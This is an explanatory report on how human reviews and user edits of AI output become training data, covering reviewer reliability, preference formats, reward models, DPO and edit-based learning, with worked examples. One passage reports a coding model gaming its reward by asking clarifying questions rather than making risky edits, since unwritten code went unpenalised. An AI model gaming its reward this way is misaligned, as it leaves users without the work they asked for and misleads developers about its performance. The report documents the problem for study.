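# Human corrections of AI output as training data: how reliable reviewers are and how much they can review

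## Reviewers, corrections and preference data

Human feedback data records how people judge or change the output of an AI system. It includes choices between two answers, scores, rewritten passages, comments, approvals and rejections. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, use it to steer a model toward answers that people want, after the model's initial training on large amounts of text. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate model learns to predict people's judgements and the language model then trains to earn high predicted scores. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers grade AI legal work, counts RLHF and a later alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), among the field's standard tools.

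A reviewer is a person who checks an AI output and whose judgement is recorded. A correction is any recorded act by which a reviewer changes, rejects or comments on an output. Developers also have people write some model answers from scratch, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

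People review a model's outputs, the developer trains on those reviews, and the new model's outputs then need review too. Old reviews lose some of their value because each model has its own habits and mistakes. According to Lambert, training works best on reviews of outputs from the current model or a close relative. A round of review and training can take weeks or only hours. A small contract with a data vendor might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to throw out a good part of the early batches. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses its users' reactions to produce a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

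### One email and the records it can leave

Suppose that a sales manager asks an AI assistant to tell a client that Tuesday's meeting has moved to Thursday at 3 pm. The assistant drafts a warm, three-paragraph email that gives the time as 2 pm. The manager now has several options, and each leaves a different record:

- The manager asks for another draft, gets two plain sentences with the right time, and picks that one. This leaves a preference pair: two outputs for the same request, with a record of which one is better.
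- The manager scores the draft, say 3 out of 5, or clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.
- The manager changes 2 pm to 3 pm and deletes a paragraph. This is an edit, and it leaves a before and an after version.
- The manager writes a comment, such as "wrong time, and too long", without repairing anything.
- The manager approves the draft and sends it as it stands.
- The manager rejects the draft and phones the client.

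These records carry very different amounts of information. An edit shows where the fault is and how to fix it. A rejection shows neither, so a developer who sees only the rejection cannot tell whether the manager disliked the tone, spotted the wrong time or preferred to call. An approval is even harder to interpret, because the record is the same whether the manager read every word or none.

Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, just better than the alternative on screen. If the other draft had given the time as 4 pm, the manager might still have picked it for being short, and a wrong email would have entered the training data marked as the better one. On some interfaces, reviewers also rate how much better the chosen answer is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but the developers reduced each rating to a simple choice between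 the two answers before training on it.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) use the example of an AI-drafted email to explain how one edit provides three training signals: a text to imitate, a preference pair, and a penalty that rises with the amount of rewriting.

### Who the reviewers are and what they want

Many reviewers are paid by the developer to judge outputs. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a screening test, detailed written instructions for each task and a shared chat room for questions. Paid reviewers want to earn the fee and have their work accepted. Mistakes in the output don't affect their own lives, so the standard has to come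 from the developer's instructions, and it can change with them. OpenAI told reviewers to put helpfulness first when it was collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Other reviewers are experts, hired because the developer cannot write down what they know. Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits bankers, lawyers and other specialists to grade AI work against detailed lists of criteria. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, Fortune, 2026) reported that Mercor had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year and advertised an average rate of $86 an hour. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour by October 2026. Experts also work for pay, often around another job, but they apply the standards of their profession,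 and a lawyer may well notice a missing clause that no instruction sheet mentions. Even simple judgements are expensive when experts make them. Yang and colleagues collected 3,069 judgements from practising lawyers and valued the time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement, though much of it was donated.

Users correct an output because they need to use it. The sales manager wants to send the client a correct email, not to train a model. Misra and colleagues argue that because users have a stake in the result, a developer can assume their edits are of reasonable quality, whereas the work of paid annotators typically needs checking. This assumption seems fair for faults that would embarrass the sender. It is weaker for other faults because users stop editing once the text is good enough, and Misra and colleagues acknowledge that an edited text may still be far from the best one.

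Users' main contribution is volume. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Cursor's autocomplete feature handles over 400 million requests a day and records which suggestions people accept or reject. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant also suggests code, announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on the suggestions that individual subscribers accept or modify, and on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, unless they opt out. Business and enterprise customers are exempt. It is unclear how well judgements from one of these groups can substitute for another's. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists as an open question whether labels from paid workers transfer to the model's eventual users.

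### How judgements become training

Most training on choices rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one output to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the short email with the right time (A) scores 1.5 and the warm one with the wrong time (B) scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that reviewers will choose A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores would give 50, and a gap of 2 would give about 88. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73. In *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

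A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number, the score r, for any answer to any request. Its scores are poor at first. For each preference pair, training shifts the gap between the two scores in favour of the answer the reviewer chose, and the shift is larger when the current scores made that choice less likely. Once the scores are roughly right, a mistaken record therefore moves them further than a correct one. In the email example, the current scores imply a probability of 0.73 that the reviewer picks A. If the reviewer does pick A, the shift is proportional to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the reviewer picks B by mistake, the shift is proportional to 0.73, in the opposite direction.

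Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, where the scores are most trustworthy. The reward model therefore scores a great many answers in place of the reviewers, and no person will read them. Each score reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the reviewers' own tastes to one number.

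DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the language model's own probabilities can serve as the score. An answer's score is β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model), where β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the starting model. This score replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula. If β is 0.1, and training has made draft A 20 times as likely as it was and draft B half as likely, the gap between their scores is 0.1 × (log 20 − log 0.5), or about 0.37, and the formula gives A a 59% chance of being preferred. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler and more stable training. DPO relies on reviewers as much as a reward model does, since both learn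 from the same pairs.

### Consistency, accuracy and validity

Reviewer reliability covers three properties, and a reviewer's judgements can have some without the others. Consistency means giving the same answer when reviewing the same item again. Accuracy means giving the right answer. Validity means that the judgement measures what the developer meant to measure.

Consistency is the easiest to check because it needs no answer key. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of what people want chatbots to do with remembered information, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called one answer much better, they favoured it again 73.9% of the time. When they had called it only slightly better, they favoured it again 58.6% of the time, and the researchers excluded these slight preferences when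 they tested models. The sample was small, but the pattern is what one would expect if many slight preferences are close to guesses. Consistency between reviewers is a separate measure. The InstructGPT reviewers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but this doesn't show how often they were right.

Measuring a reviewer's accuracy requires a standard independent of the reviewer. The time of the meeting can be checked against the calendar, but a legal brief may have no such standard. Yang and colleagues observe that a strong brief can lose on bad facts, so even the outcome of the case is a poor guide to quality. They therefore had a model write each document at three intended levels of quality and compared the lawyers' judgements with that order.

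Suppose four reviewers compare the two drafts of the email without looking at the calendar, and all four pick the warm one. A week later they see the same pair and make the same choice. Self-consistency and agreement between reviewers are both 100%, yet all eight judgements favour the email that gets the client there an hour early. Neither a majority vote nor four more reviewers who read the same way would fix this. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to score warmth above getting the time right. Yang and colleagues warn that high agreement can come from shared attention to surface features, and Lambert lists several that sway human judges, including length, formatting and the opening words of an answer.

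Whether those four reviewers were inaccurate or their judgements invalid depends on what they thought they were being asked. If they were trying to pick the draft that does its job, they got it wrong. If they thought the developer was asking about tone, they may have answered well, and the instructions are at fault. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of a reviewer who always reads "helpful" as "informative" while others read it as "emotionally supportive". Showing this reviewer the same items again won't reveal the problem, because the reviewer is sincerely and consistently judging something else. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish what reviewers are judging before working out how to combine different people's answers.

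Records from users also have validity problems, because the developer has to infer a judgement from behaviour. Cursor derived part of its reward from the code edits that its model made. Code that the model never wrote could not be penalised, so training pushed it to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The absence of a bad reaction was then no longer evidence of good work. The share of responses containing edits fell until Jackson and colleagues noticed and changed the reward.

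### The limits of review time

AI output grows much faster than the time people have to check it. Jackson and colleagues mention increases of 10 to 100 times in the volume that coding models produce. Mercor says it pays its experts about $2 million a day, which covers about 23,000 hours at $86 an hour. If those experts did nothing else and spent two minutes on each judgement, they could make about 700,000 judgements a day. That is under 0.2% of the number of requests that Cursor's autocomplete handles in a day, though most of those requests don't deserve two minutes of anyone's attention. When an AI agent works alone for hours, the user reacts less often, and to a complete result instead of a single step.

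Faster reviewing can yield more corrections, but also more wrong approvals. In an invented example, a reviewer has one hour and 60 emails to review, 6 of which contain an error. At one minute per email, the reviewer gets through all 60 and notices half of the errors. This yields 3 corrections and 57 approvals, 3 of which are wrong. At three minutes per email, the reviewer reads only 20, which contain 2 errors on average, and notices 90% of the errors. This yields an average of 1.8 corrections and 18.2 approvals, of which 0.2 are wrong.

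The fast hour produces more corrections, but about 5% of its approvals are wrong, compared with about 1% for the slow hour. These wrong approvals are label noise, meaning records that differ from the judgement they are supposed to capture. The slow hour leaves 40 emails unread, with 4 errors among them. Which hour is more useful to the developer depends on how much the wrong approvals harm training and on whether anyone could have known in advance which 20 emails to read.

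## Choosing what to ask reviewers for

A developer has to decide what to request before any reviewing starts. Lambert calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in collecting preference data. A ranking puts outputs in order, while a rating gives each output a score of its own. Most developers train on rankings, and some keep ratings as extra information. A project can also ask reviewers how strong a preference is, why they hold it, or how they would rewrite the output. For the email about the rescheduled meeting, five possible requests compare as follows:

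| Request | What it records | Work for the reviewer | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two drafts | Which draft is better | Read both and click once | Both drafts may be wrong, and a narrow win looks the same as a clear one |
| Choose and say how strongly | Which draft is better, and by how much | Read both and pick a point on a scale | People differ in what they call "much better" |
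| Rate a draft | A score that doesn't depend on another draft | Read one draft and pick a score; do it twice to compare two drafts | Two drafts can get the same score although one is better |
| Write a reason | What the reviewer noticed and chose to mention | Read, decide and write a few sentences | Writing is slow, and the stated reason may not be the real one |
| Edit the draft | The fault and a repair | Read and rewrite, for longer if there are more faults | The reviewer may stop early, or add facts that the model had no access to |

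A model can't learn from every change a reviewer makes. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinical notes drafted by an AI product and edited by clinicians. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support, such as a lab result that only the clinician had seen.

### The same answers, rated and compared

Developers often assume that choices are more reliable than ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's public dataset, half from its helpfulness part and half from its harmlessness part. Each item was a conversation with two possible replies.

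Thirty-three computer science students judged the items in two ways. In the rating task, a student saw one reply at a time and scored its quality from 1 to 5. In the comparison task, the student saw both replies, chose one or neither, and said whether the chosen reply was a little or much better. Each student did both tasks on the same items, at different times and in a different order, and two students judged each item. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

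Agreement between reviewers was about the same in both tasks. Two students made the same choice in 59% of comparisons. When Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred choices from the ratings, by checking which reply had the higher score, two students matched 54% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that happen by chance, was 0.40 for the comparisons and 0.38 for the ratings, where 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that choices are more reliable than ratings.

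However, the students mostly disagreed about different items in each task. Strong disagreements affected about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons, and these two sets of items overlapped by only 25%, so an item that divides reviewers in one format may not divide them in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled the judgements from both tasks to settle the disputed items, but this didn't produce clear answers.

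Individual students also answered differently between tasks. A student's choice in the comparison matched the one implied by their own ratings 60% of the time. In 28% of cases, one task gave a tie and the other a winner. In the remaining 12%, the student favoured opposite replies. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. They may be right, but nobody in the study did the same task twice, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the format. People change their answers even when the question stays the same, as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did after three days.

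### One collection, step by step

Companies rarely publish how they collect preference data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, are an exception. They work mainly at the chipmaker Nvidia, and they released both their data and the main rules behind it. Their reviewers worked through Scale AI. The procedure was:

1. A reviewer reads a request and two answers, and rates each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
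2. The reviewer picks one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3). The scale has no zero. A seventh option, that neither response is valid, is for pairs so bad that picking a winner is pointless.
3. The reviewer explains the choice in a free-text box.
4. Between two and four other reviewers judge the same pair independently.
5. The researchers keep the three preference scores that are closest together. If even these span more than two points, they discard the item. This removed 10% of items.
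6. They average the three scores and round to the nearest whole number. An item that rounds to 0, such as one with scores of −1, −1 and +1, is no use for training. This removed 22% of the remaining 9,125 items and left 7,118 preference pairs.

About 30% of the items dropped out altogether.

The instructions tied each strength of preference to a type of fault, so that it recorded how serious the fault was rather than how strongly the reviewer felt. Reviewers had to weigh instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They could call an answer "slightly better" only if the two were equal on instruction-following and correctness. If only one answer was correct, it was "much better". Under these rules, the short email with the right meeting time is much better than the warm one with the wrong time, even if the reviewer enjoys the warm one more.

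Even with these instructions, the reviewers agreed only moderately. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.489 on the raw scores. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's comparison task reached 0.43 on the same measure with almost no instructions, though on a slightly different scale. Discarding outliers and items with widely spread scores raised kappa to 0.843, and discarding the near-ties raised it to 0.878.

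Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but much of the rise is automatic, because keeping the three most similar scores has to increase agreement. Suppose four reviewers compare the emails, with the warm one as Response 1, and answer −2, −2, −1 and +3. The rule drops the +3 and averages the rest to −1.67, which rounds to −2, so the warm email wins. If only the fourth reviewer checked the calendar, the rule has discarded the only accurate judgement. Filtering like this improves the data when outliers come from carelessness, but it does harm when a reviewer disagrees with the others because they checked more carefully.

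### What strength, ratings and reasons add

Because the reviewers gave ratings, choices, strengths and reasons for the same answers, Wang and colleagues could train reward models on each and compare them. They used RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices without strength | 91.5 |
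| Choices with strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then choices with strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and choices did about equally well. The differences are small for a test with 2,985 items, so the table is weak evidence for any one format. The table does suggest that ratings and choices each contain information the other lacks. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, reviewers still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

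The gain from recording preference strength depended on how the researchers used it. Their best method multiplies the effect of each preference pair by its strength, from 1 to 3. In the earlier example, a reviewer who correctly picked the short email shifted the reward model's scores in proportion to 0.27. If the reviewer says "much better", that becomes 3 × 0.27 = 0.81. A reviewer who wrongly calls the other email much better shifts the scores in the wrong direction, in proportion to 3 × 0.73 = 2.19, so confident mistakes do more harm under this method. Another method, which required a wider gap between the two emails' scores when the preference was stronger, scored 91.5, no better than ignoring strength.

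Wang and colleagues found that training a model on reviewers' written reasons made the results worse. A model trained to write out a reviewer's reason along with the verdict scored 88.1, while the same kind of model scored 90.0 when trained only to name the better answer. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 items and gave reviewers little guidance on how to write the reasons. More structured reasons might work better.

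Reasons can still help a developer learn what reviewers pay attention to. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort them by topic, and it classified 61% as discussing correctness, 24% as discussing length, and only 6% as discussing stylistic qualities such as friendliness. The researchers conclude that their instructions kept reviewers focused on substance. Another possible explanation, less favourable to the instructions, is that reviewers knew which reasons they were expected to give. Someone who liked the warm email for its tone might well write that it was "clear and complete".

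### The successor dataset

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the six-point scale and the three to five reviewers per item, but expanded the dataset to 40,476 items and over 6,400 reviewers. Reviewers needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. Their reasons were 10 to 50 words long, down from an average of about 100 in the earlier dataset. Reviewers could search the internet but could not use AI tools.

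The researchers also became stricter about invalid answers. They removed an item if even one reviewer called both answers invalid, whereas the earlier project had dropped only that reviewer's judgement. This keeps pairs with no good answer out of the data, but it also removes the cases where the model fails most badly.

Scale AI's reviewers mostly called one answer "better", while the reviewers from Translated, who handled the non-English items, gave more hedged judgements. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train people to give stronger verdicts, or that the non-English requests were easier and the answers therefore closer in quality. Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the reviewers for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose scores cluster around zero, and the coding requests came from the same source as the non-English ones but drew strong verdicts. Until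 someone separates these causes, "much better" may not mean the same thing when it comes from different suppliers' reviewers.

### Time and price per judgement

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually complete figures for a project that built reward models from human and AI judgements. Reviewers took 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each preference pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. A team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months. Some of the researchers reviewed without pay, so the true cost was probably higher.

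Judgements take between ten seconds and five minutes each, so a reviewer can make between 12 and 360 an hour. Ten seconds isn't enough to read much. An average item in HelpSteer3-Preference has about 6,000 characters, counting the conversation so far and both answers. That is roughly 1,000 words, or four minutes at an ordinary reading speed. Liu and colleagues let reviewers use AI tools, and often had a model check factual and coding answers in advance, which may explain some of the fastest judgements. The reviewer was still responsible for the verdict, but a judgement that relies on a model's check is less independent than one made without it.

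A single judgement also costs less than a usable preference pair. At Liu and colleagues' prices, having three to five reviewers judge each pair would cost $0.30 to $3.50 per pair. If 30% of pairs then dropped out, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, each usable pair would cost about $0.43 to $5. Ratings on five scales and a 100-word explanation would add to that cost.

Expert judgements on long documents cost far more. Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners to check 25 simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries, with three judging each edit. They saw the original draft, the edited version and a summary by the patient's own clinician, and judged whether the change was coherent and reasonable and whether it matched the clinician's summary. The 75 judgements took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each. At Mercor's average rate of $86 an hour, each would cost about $26, compared with about $16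 for the lawyers' judgements in *JudgmentBench*.

### Feedback from people using the product

Users rarely click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and 2% of conversations contained any rating. *UXBench* (2026) reports 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions, or 0.16%.

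Users react in other ways much more often. In the same 40,000 sessions, *UXBench* counts 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased requests, 199 complaints, 187 dismissals and 756 replies sent too soon for the user to have read the answer properly. These signals are harder to interpret than a click. The researchers identified repeats by their similar wording, so someone who enjoyed a poem and asked for another could look the same as someone who hated it. They set the threshold for replying too soon based on what users did before clicking dislike, so it reflects the habits of the few people who click.

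Complaints have a similar problem. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) analyses follow-up messages in two public collections of chats, and its full title describes this feedback as "noisy as a learning signal". A user may complain because the original request was unclear or because the model refused it, and the paper examines both possibilities.

A low response rate matters less to a large service, since one that gives a million answers a day would still get 6,000 ratings at a rate of 0.6%. The more serious problem is that people who click may differ from people who don't. Suppose experienced programmers and beginners each receive 500 bad answers, and the programmers click thumbs-down on 4% of theirs and the beginners on 1%. The developer would receive 20 complaints from programmers and 5 from beginners, and could easily conclude that the product serves beginners well.

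There is little direct evidence on how large such differences are for AI assistants. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation platforms, cites earlier findings that people are reluctant to give explicit feedback on complex tasks and more willing to give it on media and entertainment. If this holds for AI assistants, developers will get the fewest ratings on difficult work, where they need them most. The study also notes that some users change their behaviour to influence what a platform shows them, so feedback that looks unintentional may be strategic.

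### Order, ties and labels

Lambert observes that researchers have done little work on how small interface changes affect people's responses. Even speed may matter, because users can think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too quickly.

The order in which reviewers see two answers may influence which one they prefer. In HelpSteer2-Preference, reviewers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of items and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured what they read last, or stronger models may have happened to write more of the second answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev's study helps to separate these explanations because students also rated each reply alone. The students preferred the first reply 43% of the time and the second 37%, but they also gave the first replies higher ratings when they saw them alone, so the gap in that study seems to come from quality. If a project randomly swaps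 the order for each reviewer, any effect of position adds noise without favouring either answer.

Reviewers still find some answers equally good when they have no option to choose a tie. Dsouza and Kovatchev allowed "no preference", and students used it 20% of the time. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did not allow it, because they wanted reviewers to look harder for differences, yet preferences averaged out to zero on 22% of their items. Some reviewers chose one answer and then wrote that the answers were equal. The researchers could detect near-ties only because several people judged each item. With one reviewer per item, a forced guess looks the same as a real preference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also told reviewers to break ties in favour of the shorter answer, so a project that kept all these tie-breaking choices would teach its model to be brief.

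Reviewers may also treat the same output differently if they think a machine produced it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, randomly labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. The mark was always wrong, as the work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the right mark.

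When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their final marks were on average about 1.6 points from the correct one, compared with about 1.4 points when the mark was labelled as a colleague's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the gap was an estimated 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but that estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for the harsh mark.

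Goulas et al. suggest that teachers left harsh marks unchanged when they thought the AI was competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The teachers gave their opinions of the marker only after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human colleague.

The proposed mark influenced teachers more than the label saying who had proposed it. Teachers who thought a colleague had made the three-point mistake still left nearly half of it in place, even with the answer key in front of them. Edits and approvals carry a similar risk because the reviewer starts from the model's version. To get an independent rating, a project can ask for it before showing the reviewer any proposed score.

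## Turning edits into training data

An edit can serve as a text to imitate, a preference pair or a penalty. Misra and colleagues give a formula for each use and prove how well each works under certain assumptions about users. To see the differences, suppose the assistant's email about the rescheduled meeting is shorter this time, and the sales manager makes two changes:

- Draft (16 words): "Hi Sam. I hope you are well! Our meeting has moved to Thursday at 2 pm."
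- Edited text (11 words): "Hi Sam. Our meeting has moved to Thursday at 3 pm."

In the formulas, x is the request and everything else the model could see, y is the draft, and y′ is the edited text. The term π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained would write y given x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the model that wrote the draft.

### Imitating the edited text

The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, makes the edited text more likely:

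maximise the average of log π(y′ | x)

A language model writes roughly one word at a time, so the log-probability of the edited email is a sum over its 11 words. Suppose the model gives "3" a probability of 0.1 and each of the other ten words a probability of 0.5. The sum is 10 × log 0.5 + log 0.1, or about −9.2. Training pushes each word up in proportion to 1 minus its probability, which is 0.9 for "3" and 0.5 for the others, so it pushes hardest on the words the model gave a low probability. If the probability of "3" rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the sum rises to about −7.2.

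The formula doesn't include the draft, so training reinforces the words the manager left alone along with the one the manager typed. It treats the edited text as ideal, which is wrong when the user only partly repairs the draft. If the manager had fixed the hour but left "I hope you are well!" to save time, the model would learn to write the pleasantry.

Misra and colleagues represent users' thoroughness as γ, the lowest probability that a user turns a draft into the best possible answer. They prove that editing multiplies the distance between the model's outputs and the ideal outputs by at most 1 − γ. Suppose the model starts 0.8 from the ideal, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, and γ is 0.25. The edited texts may still be 0.6 away, and so may a model that imitates them perfectly. More edits to the same model's drafts won't close this gap, but retraining the model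 and collecting edits to its new drafts would lower the maximum distance to 0.45 after the second round and 0.34 after the third.

### Preferring the edited text to the draft

A developer can instead treat the edit as a preference pair, with the edited text as the winner, and train with DPO:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)])

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the gap between the two scores is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5 and training makes the edited email four times as likely as before and the draft half as likely. The gap becomes 0.5 × (log 4 − log 0.5), or 1.04. The formula now gives the edited email a 74% chance of being preferred, and the loss falls to 0.30.

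This method handles partial repairs better because it only requires the edited text to be better than the draft. If the manager fixes the hour but leaves the pleasantry, the pleasantry appears in both versions and mostly cancels out, so the model learns mainly from the change to the hour.

The weakness is that the preference loss depends only on the gap. It would also fall to 0.30 if the edited email became half as likely and the draft a sixteenth as likely. The model would then write both emails less often and would more often write other texts, which no user has seen. Developers commonly counter this by adding the imitation loss, which rewards the model for writing the edited text itself.

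### Treating the number of changes as a cost

The third signal is the amount of rewriting. Misra and colleagues use edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The manager deleted five words and replaced one, so the distance is 6. Dividing by the length of the draft gives a cost, c, of 6/16, or about 0.38. The developer then trains a cost model, f, to predict this number from the request and the draft:

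minimise the average of (f(x, y) − c)²

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write drafts with a low predicted cost, plus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model:

minimise the average of f(x, y) + β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

If one user makes the six changes and another sends the same draft unedited, the cost model learns to predict the average, 0.19. The cost model never trains on the edited text, so the language model has to use trial and error to find a draft that needs less editing.

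Edit distance is a poor guide to how serious a fault is. If the only fault in an email to a client is an unwanted pleasantry, the reviewer would need to delete five of its 16 words, or 0.31 edits per word. If the only fault is the wrong meeting time, the reviewer would need to replace one of 11 words, or 0.09 edits per word. Training a model to minimise edits per word would therefore favour the email that makes the client miss the meeting. It would also favour drafts that nobody checked, since they have no edits even when they contain errors.

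The cost model can also be wrong about texts unlike those it trained on, and reinforcement learning tends to produce such texts. In their proofs, Misra and colleagues handle this by taking the highest prediction from all the cost models that fit the past edits about equally well. If three such models predict 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for a new draft, they take its cost to be 0.6. This generally takes too much computation to be practical, so they analysed the method but didn't test it.

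Their proofs suggest when each method needs the least data. Imitation works well when users repair drafts thoroughly or the model is already close to ideal. Learning from preferences works well when the recorded pairs cover the kinds of text that the trained model might write. Learning from edit cost is the best choice when neither condition holds, but edit cost follows a simple rule and the original model sometimes writes good answers. The proofs show how much data is enough, so a method may need less in practice.

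### The balance equation

Nobody asked the manager to compare two emails, so treating the edit as a preference needs some justification. Misra and colleagues provide one by assuming that users follow what they call the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user who receives y turns it into y′. The ideal model, π*, best combines low edit costs with closeness to the original model. Under this equation, users may sometimes make a text worse, but they are more likely to turn the worse text into the better one than the reverse, by the same factor that the ideal model is more likely to write the better text than the worse one.

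In this example, the ideal model would write the edited email (B) nine times as often as the draft (A). If 45% of users who receive A change it to B, then by the equation 5% of users who receive B must change it to A. If the current model answers 1,000 requests of this kind and writes A 300 times and B 100 times, users will change A to B 135 times and B to A 5 times. Of the resulting 140 preference pairs, 135 (96%) favour B.

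The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same answer. The ideal model writes each text with a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(−c(x, y)/β), where c(x, y) is now the average edit cost of that text. Substituting this and the balance equation into the count of pairs makes π_ref cancel out, which leaves:

P(B preferred to A) = sigmoid((c(x, A) − c(x, B)) / β)

This is Bradley-Terry with −c/β as the hidden score. (The published derivation omits the division by β in its last line.) In the example, the original model writes A three times as often as B, and the ideal model writes B nine times as often as A. The cost difference must therefore account for a factor of 3 × 9 = 27, which gives a probability of sigmoid(log 27) = 27/28, or 96%. The result matters because DPO assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and its usual theory covers pairs in which both answers come from the model, whereas one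 answer in an edit pair comes from a person.

Real users may not satisfy the equation, because deleting a paragraph takes a second and writing one takes several minutes. Even users who like a long and a short version equally will cut the long one more often than they expand the short one. A model trained on those edits would learn a preference for brevity that users don't have. Misra and colleagues show that the equation can hold by constructing an example with a single request in which every edit takes the same effort, unlike in ordinary writing.

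### Results with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested imitation, preferences and two combinations of them on writing tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model summarised documents or wrote emails, and a larger language model played the user. The simulated user had hidden preferences that depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for one type and a question-and-answer format for another. A thorough user edited each draft to satisfy every hidden preference, while a partial user picked only some of them to satisfy each time. Each kind of user produced 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails.

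Every trained model then faced 200 new requests from a thorough user. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better:

| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
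| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

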